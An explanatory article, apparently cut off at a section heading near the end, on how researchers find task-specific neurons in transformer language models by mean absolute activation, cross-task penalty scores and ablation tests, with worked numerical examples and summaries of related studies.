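# Finding task-specific neurons in language models by average activation and a cross-task penalty

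## What a neuron is and what it means to call one task-specific

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The same network can add numbers, translate a sentence and write a program, though nobody built separate parts for those tasks. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, want to know whether training produced such parts anyway. The smallest part they usually consider is the neuron, and they call a neuron task-specific when it seems to belong to one task more than to others. This definition is loose, and studies that use the term have often measured different things.

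### Inside the feed-forward block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta that several of the studies below used, has 32 layers. Each token passes through the stack as a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block brings in information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token by itself. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the feed-forward share of a layer's parameters as two-thirds, and researchers have mostly looked for neurons there.

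The block widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result again. In the gated form that Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use, with x for the token's normalised vector, it computes

h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ is usually SiLU (also known as Swish), σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The last step, the down-projection, maps h back to the width of the residual stream. Older models such as RoBERTa have no gate and only one input matrix, so h = f(Wx + b).

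A neuron is one entry of h. Llama-2-7b has 11,008 neurons in each layer, 352,256 in all. Each neuron has three weight vectors: a row g of W_gate, a row u of W_up and a column d of W_down. Its activation on a token is σ(g · x) × (u · x), and the block adds this activation times d to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the neuron as reading how far x points along g and along u, and writing a multiple of d.

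That multiple can be negative. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If u · x is −3 instead, the activation is −5.3, and the neuron subtracts what it would otherwise have added. A negative gate value mostly shuts the neuron off (g · x = −2 with u · x = 3 gives only −0.7). It therefore makes sense to ignore the sign when measuring how active a gated neuron is. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts a neuron as having fired only if its activation is positive. That rule suits ungated neurons, but it would count a gated neuron with an activation of −5.3 as inactive.

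Once a neuron has an address, an experimenter can change its activation while the model runs. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over some body of text. Using the average is less disruptive, because if a neuron's activation is rarely near zero, setting it to zero may cause damage simply because the value is unusual. Removing the neuron's two rows and one column from the weight matrices has the same effect as zero ablation. Amplification multiplies the activation by a factor above 1, such as 1.5 or 2. The experimenter then compares the model's performance with and without the change, and ideally repeats the test on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

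### Active, more active, needed

Calling a neuron specific to arithmetic can mean that it is active on arithmetic, that it is more active there than on other tasks, or that the model needs it for arithmetic. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

Suppose a neuron responds to digits. The size of its activation averages 3.0 over a set of arithmetic problems, which puts it among the most active neurons in its layer. It averages 2.9 when the model translates news articles full of dates and prices, so it is active on arithmetic but not selective for it. If the translation task uses small talk instead, where the neuron averages 0.2, it counts as selective even though the model hasn't changed. Ablating it leaves arithmetic accuracy unchanged at 80%, because two other neurons also respond to digits and write nearly the same vector. A different neuron might average 0.3 on every task,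 too little to stand out in any ranking, yet ablating it could reduce arithmetic accuracy to 55% if later layers depend heavily on the direction it writes.

Real models show different activity on different tasks. In *SelectInfer* (2026), a study of how to run language models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons, the most active 40% of neurons overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of prompts from the same task, but by only 24–26% between tasks. Two random sets of that size have a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either set) of 25%, so on that measure the sets for two tasks overlapped about as much as random sets would. The reason is unclear from these figures, because prompts from one dataset share a format and a vocabulary as well as a skill, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

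A neuron can be necessary for arithmetic without being specific to it, because it may be necessary for every other task too. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and suppressed each set. In Gemma-3-12B-it, Gemma-4-E4B-it and GPT-OSS-20B, performance on the other tasks mostly held up. The neurons were hardly specific in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, where performance on nearly every task fell close to zero, whichever task they had been selected for.

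Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, define a task-specific neuron as one that has a large effect on one task and a minimal effect on others. This definition is stricter than requiring only that the neuron be necessary for the task, and it does not refer to activation.

### Neurons with several functions, capabilities with many neurons

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a hypothetical neuron that would be easy to interpret. It would be strongly active on the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and push the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changed its activation. Many neurons instead respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in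 Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another that was highly active on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In language models, whole categories can similarly share neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations on each of the two classes of the IMDB film-review dataset, and found that more than 60% of the selected neurons were the same for both classes.

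The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across neurons, and the patterns overlap. With two neurons and three concepts, the patterns could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first neuron has a nonzero value in all three. A ranking by size of activation would label it a neuron for the first concept, where the size is 1 rather than 0.5, but switching it off would also distort the other two. A shortage of neurons is probably not the only cause. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights alone could produce polysemantic neurons in networks with spare capacity.

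Even if a concept is a pattern across neurons, single neurons can be worth studying because the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behaviour, so individual neurons would have no special significance. The nonlinear function removes that freedom, which gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual neurons but does not guarantee it.

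Superposition also suggests that a capability will involve many neurons, though a few hundred are enough for at least one narrow behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance whether "the parents" leads to "are" or "is". They ranked neurons by an attribution score, which estimates each neuron's effect on the output, then kept the highest and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons (the same neuron at two token positions counts twice) preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed almost all of it. In a related comparison, the set had to be about 100 times larger when they used the outputs of the down-projection, which is a strong practical reason to take activations just before it. However, agreement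 is only a choice between two verb forms. A mathematical word problem requires reading, planning and calculation, and it would be surprising if 200 neurons were enough for all of that.

### From skill neurons to task-specific neurons

Wang and colleagues approached the matter through prediction. They worked with RoBERTa-base and seven classification tasks in sentiment, inference between sentences, and topic. For each task they froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short run of artificial tokens in front of the input whose vectors training adjusts until the model does the task well. They then recorded every neuron's activation on these artificial tokens and took its mean over the training examples as a baseline. An activation above the baseline counted as a guess of "positive", one below as a guess of "negative". The neuron's score was

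predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

on separate examples, so that a neuron whose guesses are right 88% of the time and one whose guesses are wrong 88% of the time both score 0.88. Both carry the information, with opposite signs. The researchers used the best soft-prompt token for each neuron, averaged over five training runs, and called the top scorers skill neurons.

A single skill neuron classified the sentiment of film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset with 91.6% accuracy, against 91.8% for the full model with its soft prompt. On tweets with three sentiment labels, a small classifier that used the top neurons reached 56.0%, against the model's 70.0%. To test whether the model depended on skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations. This lowered accuracy far more than adding noise to random neurons. On the tweets, accuracy also fell more when the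 noise was added to skill neurons for the other two sentiment tasks than to those for unrelated tasks. These results cover only one model and English text classification.

A skill neuron is specific in another sense, because it separates the answers within one task. It might have the same average activation on sentiment analysis as on translation, so comparing averages between tasks would miss it. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by their average or maximum activation on the input tokens, as earlier studies had done, and found hardly any that predicted the labels well.

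By 2024 the search had moved to larger generative models and to gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (its error on the correct answer) changes as one nudges some quantity inside it. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, scored each neuron by

relevance = | activation × gradient of the loss with respect to that activation |

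which is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation became zero. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.01 scores 0.02, while a much quieter one with activation 0.1 and gradient 0.5 scores 0.05. They took the top 10% for each of twelve tasks in a version of Llama-2-7b that they had fine-tuned on all of them. Deactivating these neurons lowered average accuracy on the six classification tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%, against 84.8% for random neurons. On the six generation tasks, the average score for word overlap with reference texts fell from 45.6 to 32.0, against 42.3. Starting again from the original model, they then trained only the selected neurons, and classification accuracy rose from 53.3% to 83.2%, where the same amount of training on random neurons yielded 54.8%. The contrast with random neurons is clear in both experiments, though a drop to 76.0% also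 means that the model could do most of the classification work without its supposed specialists.

Song and colleagues used gradients only at special tokens, the markers that separate instructions, examples and answers. They chose these tokens because adding noise there hurt Llama-2-7b-chat's performance more than adding it elsewhere in the prompt. For each of eight tasks, they selected the 5% of neurons (17,613) whose gate weights had the largest gradients at those tokens. Suppressing a task's neurons cut average accuracy on that task from 56.8% to about 14%. It also cut average accuracy on the other seven tasks to 26.8%, compared with 54.2% for suppressing random neurons. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that allows only minimal effects on other tasks. Amplifying the neurons had much less effect. Accuracy rose on five tasks, by at most 5.1 points, and fell on three, by up to 7.0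 points, even though the researchers chose the best amplification factor for each task.

Earlier work on skill neurons was limited to tasks with a fixed list of labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, extended the method to other tasks by correlating each neuron's activation on a soft prompt with any number assigned to an example. For open-ended text, they had GPT-4 write question-and-answer pairs that used either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and they assigned each pair a number according to the skill it used. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, the best neuron's activations differed visibly between the two skills. For multiple-choice arithmetic, they used the model's loss as the number, without any skill labels. They found a neuron whose activations were lowest on multiplication questions that can be answered from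 the last digit alone, a shortcut they had not known about. They present these results as correlations and leave the question of whether the model relies on the neurons to later work.

The activation-based method needs no soft prompts, labels or gradients. One runs the model on examples of a target task and some comparison tasks, and averages the size of each neuron's activation on each task. One then subtracts a penalty for activity on the comparison tasks, ranks the neurons and keeps those that pass a cut-off. Finally, one tests the selected neurons by ablating or amplifying them. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam et al., 2026) used a close variant on Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and code. It used 800 prompts from each dataset, with reading comprehension and everyday conversation as the comparison tasks.

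## Measuring how active a neuron is on a task

The first step of the method reduces a neuron's behaviour on a whole task to one number, its mean absolute activation. For neuron i and task t,

A_t(i) = (1 / N) Σ_p [ (1 / T_p) Σ_k |h_i(p, k)| ]

Here N is the number of prompts for the task, T_p is the number of tokens in prompt p, and h_i(p, k) is the neuron's activation on token k of that prompt. The inner sum averages over each prompt's tokens, and the outer sum averages over the prompts.

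### From prompts to one number

Siam and colleagues follow this procedure closely. They took mathematics prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems, and used Python examples of at most 1,000 tokens as code prompts. They ran the model on each prompt, recorded h in every layer, took absolute values and averaged them over the prompt's tokens. Averaging as soon as each prompt is processed saves memory. In Llama-2-7b, which has 352,256 neurons, 800 prompts of 100 tokens would produce about 28 billion activations but only 282 million prompt averages.

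They also left padding tokens out of the average. To process several prompts at once, software extends the shorter ones with meaningless tokens until all have the same length, and the model computes activations on those tokens too. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on a 10-token prompt that shares a batch with a 90-token prompt. Even if its activation were zero on all 80 padding tokens, counting them would cut its average to 0.11.

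The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the same neuron averages 0.2 on the 90-token prompt. The formula above gives (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60, while pooling all 100 tokens gives (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.28. The first figure describes the neuron on a typical prompt and the second on a typical token. Both are valid, but a few long documents can dominate the pooled average. With prompt weighting, a very short prompt gives a noisy average that still counts as much as a long prompt's. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), which studies removing abilities such as coding by deleting neurons, defines mean absolute activation as a single average over the items of a dataset. If the items are tokens, this is the pooled average.

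### Which activations to record

For each token, a gated neuron computes a gate value σ(g · x), an up-projection value u · x, and their product. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a search for neurons associated with parts of speech, mentions the first two as possible places to select neurons. The choice of value can change which neuron ranks higher. For example, a neuron with g · x = 2 and u · x = 0.1 has a gate value of 1.76 and a product of 0.18, while one with g · x = 0.5 and u · x = 6 has a gate value of 0.31 and a product of 1.87. The product is the best of the three for measuring what a neuron contributes, because it is the only one the down-projection receives.

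Some studies use the word "neuron" for something other than a unit in the MLP's hidden layer. *PreMaQ* (2026), which predicts how maintainable a model's code will be before the model writes it, uses it for entries of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each entry of the MLP output mixes contributions from all the neurons in the hidden layer, so findings about such entries don't carry over to those neurons.

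Measured activity also depends on which tokens are included. Siam and colleagues recorded activations on the prompt only, which requires no text generation. But neurons that matter mainly for calculation may be inactive while the model reads a math word problem, because it hasn't started writing out the solution. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) instead counts active neurons on output tokens only. It gives two reasons: only these activations contribute directly to the generated text, and including the prompt would mix the effect of its length with the effect of its content. Prompt activations still contribute indirectly, though, since attention carries information from the prompt into every later token.

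Whether activations on the prompt can substitute for activations on the answer seems to depend on the kind of answer, and for long worked solutions the prompt alone is probably a poor sample. *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the same neurons tend to have relatively large activations across all tokens of a sequence. Its pruning method, GRIFFIN, relies on this pattern and uses the prompt to choose which neurons to keep during generation. The pattern looks less stable in reasoning models. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) plotted the activations of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics and science questions and found that important neurons became active again periodically as the model generated its answer, so its method updates the selection at intervals. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle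 (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averages over prompt tokens behave differently from averages over generated tokens, and notes that a model increasingly produces its own context as it writes.

One compromise is to include the correct answer in the input and record activations while the model reads it. *SEAP* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method that prunes a model differently for each kind of task, combined the question, the answer options and the correct answer in one text. This avoids generation, but the model then reads a solution rather than producing one.

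*PreMaQ* records only the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt. But each prompt then supplies one activation per neuron instead of one for every token, and in a chat model that activation may fall on the same formatting marker every time. A neuron that responds to digits in the middle of a problem might not activate there. An experimenter who knows where the relevant text is can average over selected positions. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, used the tokens of the answer word and of several important words. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took each neuron's maximum over all positions in a prompt and kept the 20 highest of 10,000 prompts. That works well for finding what a neuron responds to most strongly,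 but it would be a fragile measure of activity on a task because each prompt's result depends on a single token.

### Template text and extreme tokens

Averaging a neuron's activation over every token in a prompt includes the instructions around each example. Suppose each arithmetic prompt has 30 tokens of instructions and 20 tokens of problem, and a neuron averages 1.0 on the instructions and 0.2 on the problem. Its average over the prompt is 0.68. If the comparison task has no instructions and the neuron averages 0.2 there, it seems strongly selective for arithmetic, even though the difference comes entirely from the instructions. Averaging over only the problem's tokens removes this direct effect, but the instructions may still influence the result because, according to *First Activations Matter* (2024), which neurons are active on a token depends partly on the tokens before it.

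Prompt style can change activity even when the questions stay the same. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 820,000 active neurons per generated token with standard prompts on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and about 790,000 with prompts that elicited step-by-step reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite for Gemma2-9b, where step-by-step prompts activated a larger share of neurons, though at lower average intensity. Pochinkov and Schoots raise the same problem about their own experiments, where deleting neurons selected on code might remove knowledge of programming, or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. In a later version of SEAP, Liang and colleagues mix formats such as plain questions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning within each task to capture more of its variety. This should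 also make the average depend less on any one template.

A few tokens can distort the average far more than a template does. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2024) measured the vector h, the input to the down-projection, on 512 text samples. It found extremely large activations in some early and late layers of gated models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. These spikes occurred on only a couple of tokens in a text, usually the first occurrence of a token such as the start-of-text token, a newline or an apostrophe. Models without gates showed only modest values in its tests, though *Bug or Feature²* (2026) observed similar spikes in ungated blocks.

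*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token is so often involved. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and the result pushes the feed-forward block towards very large values. A spike of this kind carries no information about the task, but it can still make a neuron look task-specific. If a neuron's activation is S on the first token and b on all the others, its average on a prompt of T tokens is

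b + (S − b) / T

With S = 100 and b = 0.1, the average is 2.1 on 50-token prompts and 0.6 on 200-token prompts, so the neuron would rank as more active on whichever task has shorter prompts. Leaving out the first token is an easy fix. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) left it out in some of its analyses of the OPT models, because for many neurons the start-of-text token accounted for most of the activations.

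GRIFFIN limits the influence of extreme tokens by rescaling each token's activations before combining them. As *Scalable LLM Reasoning Acceleration with Low-rank Distillation* (2025) describes, it divides the absolute activations on each token by the length of the layer's activation vector for that token, then takes the square root of each neuron's sum of squares over tokens. In a layer with two neurons, a spike token with activations (100, 1) becomes roughly (1, 0.01), and an ordinary token with (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' mean absolute activations are 50.15 and 0.7, a ratio of 72 to 1, while their GRIFFIN scores are 1.17 and 0.80. This method gives all tokens equal weight, but it ignores real differences in how strongly the layer responds to them.

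### Dropping the sign

The formula takes absolute values before averaging because activations of +2 and −2 would otherwise cancel out and make the neuron seem inactive.

The sign of a neuron's activation is unreliable for another reason. Gerstner and Schütze point out that negating both u, the neuron's up-projection row, and d, its output column, leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. Whether a neuron's activations are mostly positive or mostly negative is therefore an arbitrary result of training.

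Taking the absolute value hides changes in the sign of a neuron's activation, which are meaningful. For example, a neuron's activation might always be +2 on arithmetic and −2 on translation. The neuron would then add a vector to the residual stream on arithmetic and subtract the same vector on translation, which is about as clear a difference between tasks as a single neuron could show. But its mean absolute activation is 2 on both tasks, so no penalty for activity on the other task could identify it as selective. Recording the signed mean as well would reveal such cases and takes almost no extra computation.

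### Other ways to summarise activity

Pochinkov and Schoots compare mean absolute activation with root mean square, standard deviation and firing frequency (the share of activations above zero). The table shows these statistics for four invented neurons observed on two tokens each, with variance in place of standard deviation.

| Activations | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Firing frequency | Variance |
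|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 50% | 4 |
| 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 0 |

Mean absolute activation is the same for the first three. Root mean square gives extra weight to large values, and its square equals the squared signed mean plus the variance (for activations of 4 and 0, this is 4 + 4 = 8). It therefore gives higher scores to neurons that are rarely but strongly active, and is more sensitive to spike tokens.

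A neuron whose activation never changes gives the rest of the model no information about the input, which is the argument for using variance. But variance within a single task can miss neurons that distinguish that task from others. A neuron with an activation of exactly 2 on every arithmetic token and 0 on all other text has zero variance on arithmetic, even though it perfectly separates arithmetic from other text.

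Firing frequency ignores the size of activations. It suits models with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to exactly zero. Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) used it on such translation models in *Neuron Specialization*. They counted a neuron as active on a sample if it was active on at least one token, so the count depends on sample length. A neuron that is active on a random 2% of tokens would count as active on 18% of 10-token samples and 84% of 90-token samples. Ignoring size matters less if neurons are either on or off. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) found that most of the neurons it labelled task-specific were nearly binary, active on factual recall and inactive on reasoning or the reverse.

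The choice of statistic matters more in some models than in others. When Pochinkov and Schoots used each statistic to select feed-forward neurons for deletion, the differences were marginal in OPT but sometimes substantial in Galactica, a model trained on scientific text. Mean absolute activation performed well most consistently, which is a practical rather than theoretical reason to use it.

### Is zero the right baseline?

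Taking the size of an activation as a measure of activity assumes that an idle neuron sits at zero. Pochinkov and Schoots state this assumption openly, and note that it holds for most but not all of the attention neurons they plotted. (These are entries of the vector inside an attention head, before its output matrix.)

Mean absolute activation is misleading if a neuron's resting activation isn't zero. A neuron that rests at 1.5 and rises to 1.7 on arithmetic scores 1.7, while one that rests at 0 and rises to 0.5 scores only 0.5, although it responds more to the task. The problem is worse for a neuron that rests at −1 and moves to 0 on arithmetic, because it scores zero on the one task that changes its behaviour. Subtracting the neuron's score on another task removes a constant offset only if the activation stays on the same side of zero.

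In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tested zero, the neuron's mean activation and its peak (the most common value in a histogram of its activations) as candidates for the resting point. Replacing a neuron's activation with any constant loses the same information, but an unusual value does further damage, so they expected the constant closest to the resting point to do the least harm. They also substituted activations from random inputs for comparison.

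Replacing half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons with their peak value lowered next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3%, compared with 49.7% for the mean and 48.0% for zero. Using activations from random inputs lowered it much further, to between 18% and 27%. The order was the same in OPT 1.3B, but the gap between the peak (44.5%) and zero (41.8%) was about as large as the variation between runs. In an image model, the choice among the three constants made no clear difference. So zero is a decent baseline for most attention neurons but not the best one. The researchers chose attention neurons because these have no activation function that favours positive values, so the evidence for feed-forward neurons is only indirect.

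A simple correction replaces |h_i| in the formula with |h_i − c_i|, where c_i is the neuron's peak or median on general text. *PreMaQ* similarly standardises each of its own features using that feature's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts.

### Adding the weights: SEAP's importance function

All of these statistics leave out the column d, which determines how much an activation changes the residual stream. SEAP includes it. Liang and colleagues define the importance of neuron i in a layer, on a given task, as a function of four quantities:

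s_i = f(μ_i, σ_i, ‖h_i‖₂, w_i)

The first three are the mean, standard deviation and length of the list of the neuron's activations, with one value per prompt, and w_i is the column of weights that the activation multiplies. For a feed-forward neuron entering the down-projection, this column is d. They test two versions of f, adapted from earlier pruning methods called FLAP and WandA:

s_F = σ_i² × ‖w_i‖₂²

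s_W = ‖h_i‖₂² × ‖w_i‖₁

Here ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of the column and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The two scores can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose one neuron has activations 4 and 0 on two prompts and the column (0.1, 0.1), while another has activations 2 and 2 and the column (1, 1). The first neuron gets s_F = 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 and s_W = 16 × 0.2 = 3.2. The second gets s_F = 0, because its activation never varies, and s_W = 8 × 2 = 16. The variance in s_F measures distance from the neuron's own mean, so there is no need to choose a resting point. One can defend the second neuron's zero because a fixed bias could replace a neuron that always adds the same vector.

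Liang and colleagues also define an average activation length, but they divide ‖h_i‖₂ by the number of prompts n instead of by √n, which would give the root mean square. As a result, a neuron with a steady activation of 2 has a value of 1.41 on 2 prompts and 0.14 on 200. This does not change the ranking of neurons within a single task, which is what SEAP uses, but it would distort a comparison between tasks with different numbers of prompts.

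In tests by Liang and colleagues, the choice between the two formulas hardly mattered. After they removed half of the prunable structure in Llama-2-7b, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 55.7% with s_F and 55.1% with s_W, compared with 67.0% for the full model. FLAP, the standard method behind s_F, doesn't use task-specific data and reached only 46.8%. Most of the gain over FLAP remained when they averaged the s_F scores over all tasks and pruned the model once instead of separately for each task; accuracy was then 54.7%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this shared version did slightly better than the task-specific one (60.9% against 60.2%). They recorded activations on texts from the benchmark tasks' training data, including the correct answers, so the scores may largely reflect what question-answering texts have in common.

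## Subtracting activity on other tasks

Ranking neurons by mean absolute activation on arithmetic mostly returns neurons that are active on everything, because activity can vary much more between neurons than it does between tasks for any one neuron. If one neuron averages about 10 on all text and another about 0.5, a shift of a few tenths between prose and arithmetic won't change their order. The same neurons then rank highest for arithmetic, code and translation. Siam and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of uneven distribution in feed-forward blocks, with some neurons active frequently and many others rarely.

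*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in two language models, most of the neurons active on any given task were also active on other tasks, and some were active on 15 tasks. The amount of sharing probably depends on the model and on the rule for counting a neuron as active. *SelectInfer* also describes neurons that are active on every task, even though the sets of neurons it found for different tasks overlapped no more than random sets would.

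*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a small experiment that suggests always-active neurons can be a poor guide to a task. The researchers gave each neuron an impact score and switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the model. Performance hardly changed when they chose the 28 with the highest average impact, or 28 at random. It fell by 17.8% when they chose the 28 whose impact differed most between HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and random inputs. This supports subtracting activity on other tasks only indirectly, because the experiment measured impact rather than mean absolute activation.

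### The penalised score

For neuron i and target task t, the penalised score is

S_t(i) = A_t(i) − λ P_t(i)

Here A_t(i) is the neuron's mean absolute activation on the target task, and P_t(i) is the mean or maximum of the same quantity over the comparison tasks. The penalty weight λ sets how much activity on the comparison tasks lowers the neuron's score. With λ = 0 the score is just A_t(i), and with λ = 1 it is how much more active the neuron is on the target task than on the comparison tasks.

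No published study appears to state this formula for several tasks with a separate coefficient λ. The formula generalises scores from different studies, which correspond to λ = 0 or λ = 1.

*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) uses the simplest version, with λ = 1. It runs GPT-2 models on prompts for a task and on neutral text, such as simple descriptive sentences, and subtracts each neuron's mean activation on the neutral text from its mean on the task. This removes neurons that are active on all text, but it can't separate arithmetic from other tasks, because a neuron that responds to digits or question marks would also be more active on "What is 847+293?" than on a plain description.

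The published method closest to the maximum penalty is Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct), from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* by Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025). They gave models questions about images from 25 cultural groups and recorded how often each neuron's gate value was positive for each group. ConAct subtracts the neuron's second-highest firing frequency from its highest, and assigns the neuron only to the group with the highest. For that group, ConAct equals the penalised score with λ = 1 and the maximum penalty, except that it uses firing frequency instead of mean absolute activation.

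They used the runner-up because comparing with the average can make a widely shared neuron look specialised. Suppose a neuron fires on 50% of tokens for 12 of the 25 cultures and never for the others. Its average is 24%, so it is 26 points above average for each of the 12. Another neuron fires on 20% of tokens for one culture and 5% for all the others, which puts it only 14.4 points above its average for that culture. Comparing with the average ranks the first neuron higher, although it doesn't distinguish one culture from eleven others. Comparing with the runner-up gives margins of 0 and 15 points, so the second neuron ranks higher.

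### Three neurons, four rankings

The choice of penalty can change which neuron ranks first, even in a small example. The table gives the mean absolute activations of three invented neurons on arithmetic, code and question answering, followed by three scores for arithmetic.

| Neuron | Arithmetic | Code | Question answering | λ = 1, mean | λ = 1, maximum | Ratio to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
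| N1 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| N2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 12 |
| N3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2 |

N1 is always active, N2 is weakly active, and almost only on arithmetic, and N3 is active on both arithmetic and code. The raw averages (λ = 0) give the order N1, N3, N2. Subtracting the mean activity on the other tasks (λ = 1) gives N3, N2, N1, with N3 first because its low activity on question answering offsets its high activity on code. Subtracting the maximum instead removes that advantage and gives N2, N1, N3, while dividing by the mean gives N2, N3, N1.

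To find where the order changes, one can treat each score as a straight line in λ. With the mean penalty, the lines are

S(N1) = 10 − 9.5λ

S(N2) = 0.6 − 0.05λ

S(N3) = 2 − λ

N3 overtakes N1 at λ ≈ 0.941, where 10 − 9.5λ = 2 − λ. N2 overtakes N1 at λ ≈ 0.995 and N3 at λ ≈ 1.474. With the maximum penalty, N1 and N3 have penalties of 9.6λ and 1.8λ. N2 then overtakes N3 at λ = 0.8 and N1 at λ ≈ 0.984, and N3 overtakes N1 at λ ≈ 1.026.

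A half-strength penalty therefore does very little here. At λ = 0.5 with the mean, N1 still scores 5.25, compared with 1.5 for N3 and 0.575 for N2. Close to λ = 1, small changes in λ strongly affect the scores of always-active neurons. Raising λ from 0.95 to 1.05 lowers N1's score from 0.975 to 0.025, while N2's barely changes.

A very large λ causes a different problem. A dead neuron, with an activation of zero on every task, scores zero for any λ. Any other neuron's score is positive only while λ is below A_t / P_t, the ratio in the last column of the table. With the mean penalty, the dead neuron outranks N1 once λ exceeds 1.05, N3 once it exceeds 2 and N2 once it exceeds 12. As λ grows, the ranking increasingly favors neurons with low activation on the comparison tasks, even if they are also inactive on the target task. This makes λ = 1 a reasonable default for a difference score, though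 the example shows that nearby values are worth checking.

### The average over all tasks

Some studies compare a neuron's activity on one task with its average over all tasks, including the target. This gives exactly the same ranking as λ = 1 with the mean penalty. With K tasks in total, the overall average is

M(i) = [A_t(i) + (K − 1) P_t(i)] / K

Subtracting it from the activity on the target task leaves

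A_t(i) − M(i) = ((K − 1) / K) × [A_t(i) − P_t(i)]

The factor (K − 1) / K is the same for every neuron, so it can't change their order. In the example, K = 3 and the factor is two-thirds. N1's overall average is 9.67 and its deviation is 0.33, which is two-thirds of 0.50. The deviations of N2 and N3 are 0.37 and 0.67.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues used a version of this score, mean activation difference (MAD), as one of the baselines for ConAct. They calculated it from firing frequencies and took the absolute value of the deviation. The equivalence then no longer holds, because a neuron can rank highly for a task on which it is unusually inactive. If one applies MAD to the mean absolute activations above, the top neuron for question answering is N3, whose activity on that task is 1.13 below its average. Such a neuron may be worth finding, but calling it a question-answering neuron would be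 misleading. To find only neurons with extra activity, one would keep the sign of the deviation.

### Ratios, shares and entropy

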